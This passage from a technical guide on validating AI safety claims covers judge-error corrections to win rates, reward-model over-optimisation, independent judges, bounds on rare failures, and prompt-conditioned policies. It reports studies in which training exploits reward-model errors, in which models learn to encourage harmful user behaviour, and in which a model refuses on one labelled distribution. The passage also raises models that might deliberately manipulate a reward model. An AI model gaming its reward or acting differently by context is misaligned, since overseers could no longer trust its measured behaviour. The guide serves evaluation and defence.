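The scores were less informative about reinforcement learning. In experiments with 17 reward models, results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the language model being trained, or was trained on different prompts. Some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark did little to improve the language model. Although these experiments used reward models to train a language model rather than to evaluate a finished one, they show that a reward model's usefulness can depend on which model and prompts the developer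 uses, which a general benchmark can't measure.

### Labelling the two models' answers

The most direct test uses the same two models and the same prompt sets as the safety case:

1. Draw a random sample of answer pairs from each prompt set. Choosing only pairs with a large score gap would make the judge look too accurate, because those are probably the easiest pairs.
2. Hide the models' names and the judge's scores, and shuffle the order of the answers.
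3. Ask people which answer is better, using the meaning of "better" in the safety claim.
4. Compare the labels with the judge's verdicts, separately for pairs on which the trained model's answer is truly better and pairs on which the checkpoint's is.

The last step gives two accuracies, where a is the judge's accuracy on pairs in which the trained model's answer is truly better, and b is its accuracy on pairs in which the checkpoint's answer is truly better. A judge that favours the trained model's style will have a high a and a low b, but overall accuracy hides this difference because it combines the two.

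The labels define what "truly better" means here, so labelling mistakes distort the estimated win rate. Suppose the trained model is better on 87.5% of prompts, but labellers pick the wrong answer 10% of the time. They will choose the trained model on 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1, or 80%, of prompts. Correcting the judge to match these labels would give a win rate of 80% instead of 87.5%. Collecting several labels per pair reduces the effect of random mistakes, and specialised topics need qualified labellers, but neither measure helps if all the labellers share the same bias.

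### Correcting the win rate

Let s be the true share, meaning the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer is truly better, and let w be the win rate. Ignoring ties, the judge can award a win in two ways. The trained model's answer is better and the judge gets it right, which happens on a share s × a of prompts. Or the checkpoint's answer is better and the judge gets it wrong, which happens on a share (1 − s) × (1 − b). Therefore

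w = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

Collecting the terms in s gives w = 1 − b + s × (a + b − 1), so

true share = (w + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

The table applies this to the developer's two win rates, with invented values for a and b.

| Prompt set | w | a | b | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 80% | 90% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Out-of-domain, equal errors | 70% | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Out-of-domain, lower accuracy | 70% | 65% | 65% | 117% |
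| Out-of-domain, judge favours the trained model | 70% | 95% | 40% | 29% |

In-domain, the true share is (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.70 / 0.80, or 87.5%. This is higher than the win rate because equal error rates in both directions pull a win rate towards 50%. With 80% accuracy out-of-domain, the true share is 83%. The 10-point drop in the win rate would then reflect a real decline of only about 4 points, and the judge's lower accuracy would account for the rest.

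A true share of 117% is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. If the judge is right 65% of the time on both kinds of pairs, even a model that is better on every prompt will win only about 650 times in 1,000, and chance variation in the wins is unlikely to raise that to 700. The accuracy estimate may be too low, since 100 labels would leave a margin of error of about 9 points. If the judge's accuracy were 74%, the true share would be 92%.

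Alternatively, the judge's errors may be unequal. If its overall accuracy is 65% and we know nothing more about a and b, the true share could be anywhere from 35% to 95%.

In the last row, the trained model is truly better on about 286 prompts, and the judge picks it on 271 of those. But the judge also picks it on 429 of the 714 prompts where the checkpoint is better. The total is still 700 wins, although training made the answers worse on most prompts.

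The formula also shows how biased a judge must be to produce the win rate when neither model is better overall. In that case s is 0.5 and the first equation becomes a − b = 2w − 1, so a 70% win rate would require a to exceed b by 40 points. RM-Bench found a gap of 42.4 points for the Skywork model, whose accuracy was 89.0% when style favoured the right answer and 46.6% when it favoured the wrong one. If the trained model always wrote in the more elaborate style and the judge had these accuracies, a 70% win rate would imply a true share of only 47%.

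The two accuracies can differ even if the judge has no preference for either model's style. The earlier split of the out-of-domain set had 450 wins on 500 legal questions and 250 on 500 medical ones. If the judge is right 95% of the time on law and 65% on medicine, whichever model is better, the true shares are 94% on law and 50% on medicine, or 72% overall. A developer who used the judge's overall accuracy of 80% for both a and b would get 83%. The judge makes most of its mistakes on medicine, where the checkpoint is better more often than on law, so b is lower than a across the whole set. Measuring a and b separately for each topic avoids this error.

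For the same reason, the developer shouldn't use in-domain accuracies to correct win rates on new prompts. With a and b both at 90%, a 70% win rate gives a true share of 75%, but in the table's out-of-domain examples the true share ranges from 29% to 83% for the same win rate.

### How uncertain the corrected share is

The corrected share inherits the sampling error in w, a and b. If the developer estimates the accuracies on different pairs from those used for the win rate, the standard error of the true share is approximately

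√(SE(w)² + s² × SE(a)² + (1 − s)² × SE(b)²) / (a + b − 1)

where SE means standard error. The less accurate the judge, the smaller the denominator and the larger the uncertainty. If a + b is close to 1, the judge is no better than guessing and the win rate says almost nothing about the true share.

Suppose the developer labels 200 extra out-of-domain pairs and finds that a and b are both 80%. If the true share is 83%, the trained model would be better on about 167 of these pairs and the checkpoint on only 33. The estimate of b would rest on those 33 pairs, so its margin of error would be nearly 14 points. The formula gives a margin of about 10 points for the corrected share, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 94%. The uncorrected win rate has a margin of 2.8 points, but that covers only sampling error in the judge's verdicts and doesn't account for how they differ from people's.

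With 200 labels and accuracies of 95% and 40%, the interval would run from about 10% to 47%. This interval is wide but would still be enough to reject a claim that the new answers are usually better.

The developer could also ignore the judge and report the share of the 200 labels that favour the trained model. That estimate would be 83% with a margin of about 5 points, half the margin of the corrected share. The correction is less precise because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's errors, not to estimate directly how often the trained model is better.

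It's possible to use both kinds of information. The developer can label a random sample of the judge's wins and a random sample of its losses, then calculate

true share = w × (share of wins that are correct) + (1 − w) × (share of losses that are incorrect)

Suppose the reward model's win rate is 70%, and people agree with 95 of 100 sampled wins but disagree with 56 of 100 sampled losses, judging the trained model better on those 56. The estimated true win rate is then 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.56, or 83%, with a margin of about 4 points. An estimate calculated this way always lies between 0% and 100%. Sampling losses separately also helps because they include many of the pairs on which the checkpoint is better.

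The formula with a and b is still useful when the labels come from a slightly different comparison, such as one using the previous checkpoint in the same training run. The trained model's true share may have changed since then, while the judge's errors may have stayed similar. The developer would need a small set of new labels to check whether the errors are still similar, since further training changes the answers and can lead the judge to make new errors.

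These margins assume independent prompts. If the prompts come from 50 templates, the developer should sample pairs from many templates and calculate the margins by template, because a judge that misreads one prompt will probably misread others built from the same template.

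## Checking whether training has exploited the judge

If the reward model used in training also produced the developer's 800 in-domain wins, it was grading answers from a model trained to raise its scores. The win rate then partly measures how well training raised those scores, including any increase from answers the reward model scores too highly.

Suppose each score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both have a standard deviation of 1 point. An answer can score highly because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and most high-scoring answers have some of each. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error both follow normal distributions,

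expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

where quality and score are both measured from their averages. The fraction here is 1/2, so an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. Selecting answers for their scores also selects them for their errors.

Best-of-n sampling can exploit any kind of error in the reward model, because the reward model scores every candidate answer. A trained model answers new prompts without access to the scores, so it can exploit only errors that follow a pattern, such as overrating long or confident answers. These patterns also apply to the test prompts, so holding prompts out of training doesn't remove their effect on the win rate.

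Independent errors would make the improvement smaller than it looks but wouldn't reverse it, because expected quality in the formula always rises with the score. Quality can fall when training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the reward model has learned to favour length, so training makes answers longer even after extra length stops helping.

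### How true quality rises and falls

Measuring over-optimisation with human labellers is expensive, because it takes many labels to detect small changes in quality. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model, with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores.

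The gold reward rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint, the researchers fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting checkpoint, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants fitted to each experiment. Roughly, α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how soon errors outweigh the gains. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed that it predicted results for up to 60,000. They caution that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting checkpoint.

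Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4 for a reinforcement-learning run. The slope of the curve, α − β log d − β, is zero when log d = (1 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 1.5, so the gold reward peaks at d = 4.48, or a KL divergence of about 20 nats. It returns to the checkpoint's level when log d = α/β = 2.5, at about 148 nats. For simplicity, the table assumes that the training reward model's score rises by 1 point per unit of d. In the experiments, that score rose roughly in line with d at high KL divergence.

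| KL divergence, in nats | Gain in training reward model's score | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.8 |

Between 20 and 148 nats, the training reward model's score more than doubles while the whole improvement in quality disappears. A win rate based on that score would not show this loss. A developer who used a perfect judge only once could still be misled, because the gain in gold reward is 1.5 at both 5 and 50 nats.

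These numbers don't give a safe limit for other training runs. If β were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the peak would move from 20 nats to about 106. In the experiments, β was smaller for larger reward models, so training against a larger reward model could go further before gold reward began to fall. The size of the language model mattered much less. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

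A developer who used a KL penalty may still have over-optimised the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, it raised the training reward model's score but left the gold reward about the same. The penalty could therefore raise the win rate under the training reward model without improving the answers. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may depend on their training settings.

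The experiments also don't measure how the gold reward model may differ from what people want, and the smaller reward models may share its mistakes. Gao and colleagues didn't expect that their language models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they caution that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### How much optimisation the preference data supports

A reward model trained on few comparisons is easier to exploit. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on guessing, and that more data led to higher gold reward, but they found no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

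gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The symbols have these meanings:

- The gain is the average gold reward after optimisation minus the starting model's average.
- σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across possible answers.
- K is the KL budget, the furthest the optimised model may move from the starting model, in nats.
- M is the number of comparisons in the preference data.
- p is the probability that an answer drawn from the pool of all possible answers is a candidate for a given prompt.

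The formula uses the smaller of K and the logarithm. The first limit arises because a model that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate entirely on the best answers. Best-of-four, for example, uses 0.64 nats, so its gain can't exceed 1.13σ. With a perfect judge and normally distributed quality, its actual gain is 1.03σ.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are candidates for a new prompt. The researchers assume that the gold rewards of different answers are independent, so the comparisons provide no information about answers they don't include. The model can therefore do no better than find the best of about 2pM answers, and the average value of the best of N normal draws grows only with the square root of log N.

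With σ = 1, K = 10 and M = 300,000, the limits are:

| p | 1 + 2pM | log(1 + 2pM) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6,001 | 8.70 | 4.17 |
| 0.0001 | 61 | 4.11 | 2.87 |

The KL budget alone would allow a gain of 4.47, so the data limits the gain in both rows. Aouad and colleagues recommend that the KL budget grow in line with log(pM), which is 8.0 in the first row and 3.4 in the second. A budget that grows faster risks over-optimisation.

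The researchers describe p as a stylised measure of how much the suitable answers to different prompts overlap, and say it isn't central to their analysis. Developers have no obvious way to measure p, so they can't use the formula to certify a particular KL budget. But the formula does suggest a reason for concern about out-of-domain prompts, because if they have less in common with the preference data, their p would be lower, and an amount of optimisation that the data supports in-domain could be too much for them. This inference goes beyond the theorem, which uses the same p for every prompt.

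Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, which labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels, then used these smaller models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest gold reward reached with each amount of training data.

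For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. When noise changed about a third of the labels, √(log M) still explained about 95% to 96%. If the peak follows √(log M), the benefit of more data diminishes quickly, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

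The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning. The researchers leave tests with human preferences and actual training to future work. A developer can't use their curves to set a KL limit. The developer should still report how many comparisons the reward model learned from and which kinds of prompt they covered, because a win rate after heavy optimisation deserves more suspicion when the preference data is limited.

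### Why accuracy doesn't reveal over-optimisation

Two reward models with the same accuracy on a test set can produce very different trained models. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same base model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs.

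For each pair, the researchers optimised a language model against the substitute and compared the resulting gain in gold reward with the gain from optimising against the gold reward model. More accurate substitutes generally produced larger gains, but the rank correlation was only 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Substitutes with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different gains.

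If a reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, its accuracy would determine how much of an increase in its score was real:

| Accuracy | Share of the score increase that is real |
|---|---|
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

Wen and colleagues found results that didn't fit this pattern. When they used one reward model as gold, the gold reward hardly fell under heavy best-of-n selection, whichever substitute they used to select. When they used another as gold, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly all the substitutes, including some about as accurate as those in the first case.

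Accuracy measures errors on a fixed set of pairs, but optimisation changes how often each kind of answer appears. Suppose two reward models are both 80% accurate. The first makes its mistakes on close calls, where a wrong choice does little harm. The second also overrates answers with invented citations, which appear in only 1 in 100 test pairs. Reinforcement learning could make invented citations common, and the second reward model would give those answers higher scores.

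For reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted results better when the test pairs contrasted one of the best answers with a middling one, since training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. A developer should therefore check that the judge ranks high-scoring answers correctly. Wen and colleagues' reward models differed only in their labels, so reward models built from different data or base models might vary even more at the same accuracy.

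### Choosing independent judges

The simplest check is to have an independent judge compare the same answers. Suppose the developer does this for both prompt sets and gets the results below, which are invented for illustration.

| Judge | In-domain win rate | Out-of-domain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward model | 80% | 70% |
| Independent judge | 74% | 52% |

The judges roughly agree in-domain, but the independent judge finds almost no improvement out-of-domain. The trained model may be exploiting the training reward model's errors on out-of-domain prompts, or the independent judge may be close to guessing on them. To find out which, the developer can have people label the pairs on which the judges disagree. If 240 pairs are wins only according to the training reward model and 60 only according to the independent judge, labeling a random sample of the 240 would show whether those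 wins are real.

Two judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Reward models trained on the same preference data learn the same labelling habits, so if labellers rewarded a confident tone, both models probably will too. Judges built on the same base model can share gaps in knowledge even if their preference data differs. For example, if the base model never learned that two drugs interact dangerously, both judges could give a high score to an answer that recommends taking them together.

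A judge can also be indirectly related to the training reward model. If a developer trains a reward model on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, and then uses GPT-4 as the independent judge, GPT-4 will tend to confirm preferences that the reward model learned from its labels.

Adding more judges helps only if their errors differ. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of prompts.

| How the errors relate | Majority verdicts that are wrong | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
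|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 1.5% |
| Half of each judge's errors shared by all three | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| All errors shared | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, all three judges are wrong together on 10% of prompts and otherwise make independent errors. This barely changes how often the majority verdict is wrong, but it makes a unanimous verdict about nine times as likely to be wrong. A developer who treats unanimous verdicts as settled would miss the errors that all three judges share.

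The developer can use human labels to estimate how much two judges' errors overlap. If each judge is wrong on 40 of 200 labelled pairs and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 8 of the same pairs. If both are wrong on 25, they share many of their errors. This doesn't prove that the judges have a common origin, because some pairs are hard for any judge, but it does mean that the second judge adds less evidence than it seems to.

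The best set of judges would therefore include people, as well as reward models with different base models and different preference data. The developer should report each judge's win rate separately, because averaging the out-of-domain results of 70% and 52% would hide the disagreement.

### What disagreement between judges has shown

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the choice of training method depended on the judge. It compares standard reinforcement learning with a version that also rewards exploring unfamiliar word choices, which aims to make answers more varied without lowering their quality. The table gives average scores for two of the four language models trained on UltraFeedback.

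| Language model and training method | Training reward model, UltraFeedback prompts | GPT-4, MT-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, standard | 0.63 | 5.75 |
| Gemma-7B, with curiosity | 0.62 | 5.96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, standard | 1.00 | 3.71 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, with curiosity | 0.97 | 4.18 |

The training reward model scored the two methods about equally, while GPT-4 scored the curiosity-trained models higher. But the prompts changed along with the judge, so the curiosity-trained models may have improved mainly on the new prompts in MT-Bench, or GPT-4 may give credit for something that the reward model doesn't. Running both judges on both prompt sets would have separated these explanations. Sun and colleagues also report GPT-4 win rates of about 60% for the curiosity-trained models, but there GPT-4 was judging which set of answers was more varied, so those win rates aren't evidence of better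 quality.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, April 2026) shows how a training judge can reward harmful behaviour. The researchers trained 11 open models to answer simulated users who wanted therapy, advice about risky habits or opinions on politics. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, set the reward by predicting how satisfied each user would be. Half of the users wanted harmful encouragement, such as a reason to drink, or agreement with their political views. A separate judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored harmful behaviour, so that a model couldn't look safe just by satisfying the judge it had trained on.

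In the therapy setting, the three largest models in one family reached similar rewards but differed in how much they encouraged harmful behaviour. Win rates based on the reward could therefore have been similar for models with very different safety problems. The 4-billion-parameter model's encouragement of harmful behaviour did not increase during the first half of training but then rose sharply, so a check at the halfway point would have missed the rise.

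The researchers tested their judges by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 score 3,300 of the answers again. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of answer pairs that two judges rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Score | Original judge | Kendall's tau with Claude | Scores within one point of Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 11.6% |
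| Harmful behaviour | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.745 | 81.9% |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.438 means the judges ranked about 72% of pairs in the same order, and 0.745 means about 87%. Eshuijs and colleagues think agreement on the reward was lower because the instructions described the user's wishes in one sentence and left much else open, such as writing style. The question used for the harm score was more concrete. But the original judges also differed, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may be a weaker judge, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

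The three researchers also rated 150 answers without seeing the judge's scores or which model wrote each answer. GPT-4.1-mini ranked the answers about as consistently as one of the researchers did, but it scored the answers in the therapy and advice settings as less harmful than the researchers did. In the advice setting, its average was 2.5 on a five-point scale, while theirs was 3.3. A constant difference like this cancels out when the judge compares two models, but it would make a claim about the absolute level of harm too optimistic.

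The researchers then examined answers to the users who wanted encouragement, to see what the judge had rewarded besides harmful behaviour. In the therapy and advice settings, answers that included questions for the user tended to earn more reward, and answers with cautious phrases such as "important to consider" tended to earn less. A developer can similarly test whether length, formatting or cautious wording predicts the gap between the two models' scores. If the trained model wins mostly when it leaves out a warning, its wins are poor evidence for a safety claim.

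### Plotting the win rate against KL divergence

A single independent win rate doesn't show whether more training would improve the model or whether training has already harmed it. The developer should save several checkpoints during training and compare each with the starting checkpoint, using the same prompts and judges. In this invented example, the last row gives the results for the finished model, and all comparisons use the 1,000 in-domain prompts.

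| KL divergence, in nats | Win rate, training reward model | Win rate, independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% |
| 3 | 68% | 64% |
| 6 | 74% | 67% |
| 10 | 78% | 64% |
| 15 | 80% | 58% |

The independent judge's win rate is 58% at both 1 and 15 nats, but the finished model is well past the peak of 67%. The fall from that peak is larger than its margin of error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The developer should plot a similar curve for the out-of-domain prompts and measure the KL divergence on them too, because a model can move further from its checkpoint on some kinds of prompt than on others.

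In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) plotted win rates this way for DPO and two related methods. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Some models with weak penalties performed best after only a quarter of the training data. A developer who used DPO therefore can't rule out over-optimisation just because DPO uses no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

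Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent the decline, so checking that answers haven't grown longer isn't enough. The implicit reward's accuracy had no clear relationship with the win rate among models of the same size, so it wasn't a useful check either. This study compared model outputs with a fixed set of summaries, so the win rates don't directly measure improvement over the starting checkpoint, but the shape of the curve still shows when further training stopped helping.

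If the developer uses such a curve to choose a checkpoint, the judge has influenced which model they release. In the invented example, the 6-nat checkpoint may have ranked first partly because the judge overrates some of its answers. The developer should confirm the choice with new prompts and a judge that wasn't used to make it.

### Labelling the largest wins

The largest score gaps are a good place to look for exploitation. If the judge's errors were only independent noise, people should agree with it more often as the gap grows. If the judge strongly prefers answers that people don't like, that suggests training has exploited something the judge overrates.

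The developer can take the 100 in-domain wins with the largest score gaps and mix them with 100 drawn at random from the other 700. People choose the better answer in each pair without knowing which model wrote each answer, how the judge scored it, or which group the pair came from. Suppose they agree with the judge on 88 of the random wins but only 61 of the large-gap wins. The 27-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

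The scores also predict how often people should agree with the judge. If the score gap is at least 3 points on each of the 100 largest wins, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts agreement on at least 95 of them. Agreement on only 61 would show that the judge is badly overconfident on the wins that matter most.

The labellers need enough time and knowledge to check the answers, because training may have exploited a weakness that people share with the judge. If both favour confident explanations even when they are wrong, labellers who read quickly will repeat the judge's mistake. For factual questions, labellers should check the claims against reliable sources before choosing.

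The developer should read the disputed pairs and look for a common feature. If most of the overrated answers include invented references, for example, the developer can search all 800 wins for references and check them. These labels shouldn't be used on their own to correct the win rate, because they come from the largest wins, which aren't a random sample.

If the checks reveal exploitation, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, or collect new labels on the trained model's answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model by assuming that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances add up. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, splitting training to 20 nats into two stages of equal d, with a new reward model for the second, would raise the gain in gold reward from 1.8 to 3.0. Because the new reward model would also be used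 in training, the developer would have to repeat the checks on the resulting model.

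## Looking for failures that an average win rate misses

Suppose two training runs each produce a model that wins on 700 of the 1,000 out-of-domain prompts. The first model loses on the other 300 because its answers are slightly clumsier. The second loses on 295 for the same reason, and on the last five it tells users to take a dangerous dose of a drug. The second run raised severe failures from 0 in the starting checkpoint to 5 in 1,000, but even a judge that makes no errors would give both models a win rate of 70%.

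The average score gap can also miss these failures. If each ordinary win or loss has a gap of 0.5 points, the first model's average gap is 0.20. If the judge takes off 10 points for each dangerous dose, the second model's average gap is 0.15. Many harmless changes could cause a drop of that size, and there would be no drop if the judge failed to detect the danger.

### Classifying each answer on its own

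To find the five failures, the developer has to classify every answer as acceptable or not, without reference to the other model's answer. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI did this for an earlier generation of models. The models are now old, but the design is still useful:

1. A written policy sets the right response to each kind of request. The model should comply, refuse briefly, or, for example when a user mentions self-harm, decline with sympathy.
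2. A language model acting as grader answers narrow yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it complies with any part of the request or criticises the user.
3. Fixed rules turn those verdicts into a class, such as "contains disallowed content".
4. Researchers label a small set of answers by hand, 518 in this case, to tune the grader's instructions and set its thresholds.

The researchers also had people classify answers from three models, with the models' names hidden and the answers in random order.

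| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels added | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

A single preference win rate would have merged the two columns and might also have missed the harm. On prompts that called for a refusal, the reward model trained only on helpfulness data did not distinguish ideal refusals from poor ones or from answers with disallowed content.

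The grader needs testing too. The largest grader was right on 93.6% of the yes-or-no questions, but the next largest was right on only 74.8%. The automated evaluation also reused questions from the training reward, and Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the two could share errors. The people who checked the answers labelled them blind, but they were researchers on the team, so their labels were not fully independent.

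Even a good grader produces false alarms when harm is rare. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, it will flag about 10 of 1,000 answers even when none is harmful. People should therefore read every flagged answer before the developer counts it as a failure.

### What a clean result shows

Mu and colleagues report the 100% in the table with a standard error of 0.0%. The usual formula gives zero whenever a test finds no failures, however few prompts it used, so the developer needs a different calculation to estimate the uncertainty.

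If a model fails on a share p of prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance of no failures on n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

upper bound ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no failures in n randomly sampled prompts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 1,000 prompts, the bound is 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 failures in a million similar prompts. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than 5 in 100 such tests would find no failures.

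For other confidence levels, the developer can replace 3 with −ln(1 − confidence). At 99%, this is 4.6, and the bound rises to 0.46%. A single failure also makes a low rate much harder to establish:

| Rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Prompts needed with no failures | Prompts needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

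In the example, the trained model failed five times in 1,000, so its true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 1.2%. The checkpoint had no failures, which doesn't prove that its rate is zero. But if each failure were equally likely to come from either model, all five would come from the trained model only 1 time in 32. The developer should treat that as a warning and test more prompts of the kind that produced the failures.

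Like the margins for win rates, the bound assumes independent prompts. If the 1,000 prompts came from 50 templates, each of which either always caused a failure or never did, the upper bound would be about 6%.

It also assumes that the grader catches every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. A formula from disease control shows how much this matters. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which concerns a parasitic infection, gives the expected number of positive tests as

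N × (a + (b − a) × p)

where N is the number of people tested, p is the share infected, a is the false-positive rate and b is the share of infections that the test detects. For a language model, careful human review of flagged answers can bring a close to zero. The expected count is then N × b × p, and the upper bound after a clean result becomes 3/(N × b). If the grader catches only 60% of severe failures, a clean set of 1,000 gives a bound of 0.5%. The developer can estimate b by planting answers known to be harmful among the ones being graded.

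The definition of failure also matters. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries to forecast failures in use, and repeats the forecast under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest also counts missing refusals and gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, while Gemma produced almost none. Over a million queries, counting gibberish would add about 61,000 failures to GPT-OSS's forecast and hardly any to Gemma's.

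### Why more prompts may not be enough

Deployment can reveal failures that a test missed even if both draw on the same prompt distribution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that users often send orders of magnitude more queries than a test contains. If a model fails once in 100,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 has a 1% chance of finding a failure, while a million queries would produce about ten failures. The paper therefore tries to forecast rare failures from a continuous measure of each query's risk instead of counting observed failures.

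*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far finding no failures should change a reviewer's mind. Suppose the reviewer thinks that failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely. A thousand prompts would produce no failures 37% of the time at the higher rate and 61% of the time at the lower one. If none of them fails, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 38%. Reducing the odds of the higher rate tenfold would take about 4,600 prompts without a failure.

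A more discriminating test needs far fewer trials. Kaur imagines an attack that gets harmful responses from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. If the attack fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, since 0.1/0.9 is 1/9. Matching that would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts. If the attack also works 90% of the time on a safe model, its failure provides no evidence. The developer therefore needs to know how the attack performs on both kinds of model, and can find out partly by trying it on models that researchers have deliberately made unsafe.

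These stress tests help find failures, but the developer still needs a random sample of expected traffic to estimate how often those failures occur in ordinary use.

### When behaviour depends on the prompt

The failures discussed so far are rare and scattered, but a model can also fail on every prompt of one kind and on no others. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built small models in which successful training on one kind of prompt destroyed performance on another.

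They used multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and put one of two labels before each: "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The questions were identical under both labels. The researchers then defined two policies, meaning rules for how to respond:

- Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B.
- Bob refuses under label A and answers correctly under label B.

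Each answer included the policy's name, as in "I am Alice, the answer is [B]", so the researchers could see which policy the model was following.

They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on 1,500 examples that combined 375 questions with both labels and both policies. The model then followed each policy about half the time. Next, they applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the names. After this training, the model followed Alice almost every time. Across five runs, its average accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B.

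The science questions were the same, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them. Its accuracy under label A ended close to the original Gemma model's 65%. Training on label B instead reversed the pattern, and accuracy under label A fell to zero.

The pattern also appeared in other models:

| Model | Accuracy under label A | Accuracy under label B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
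| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |

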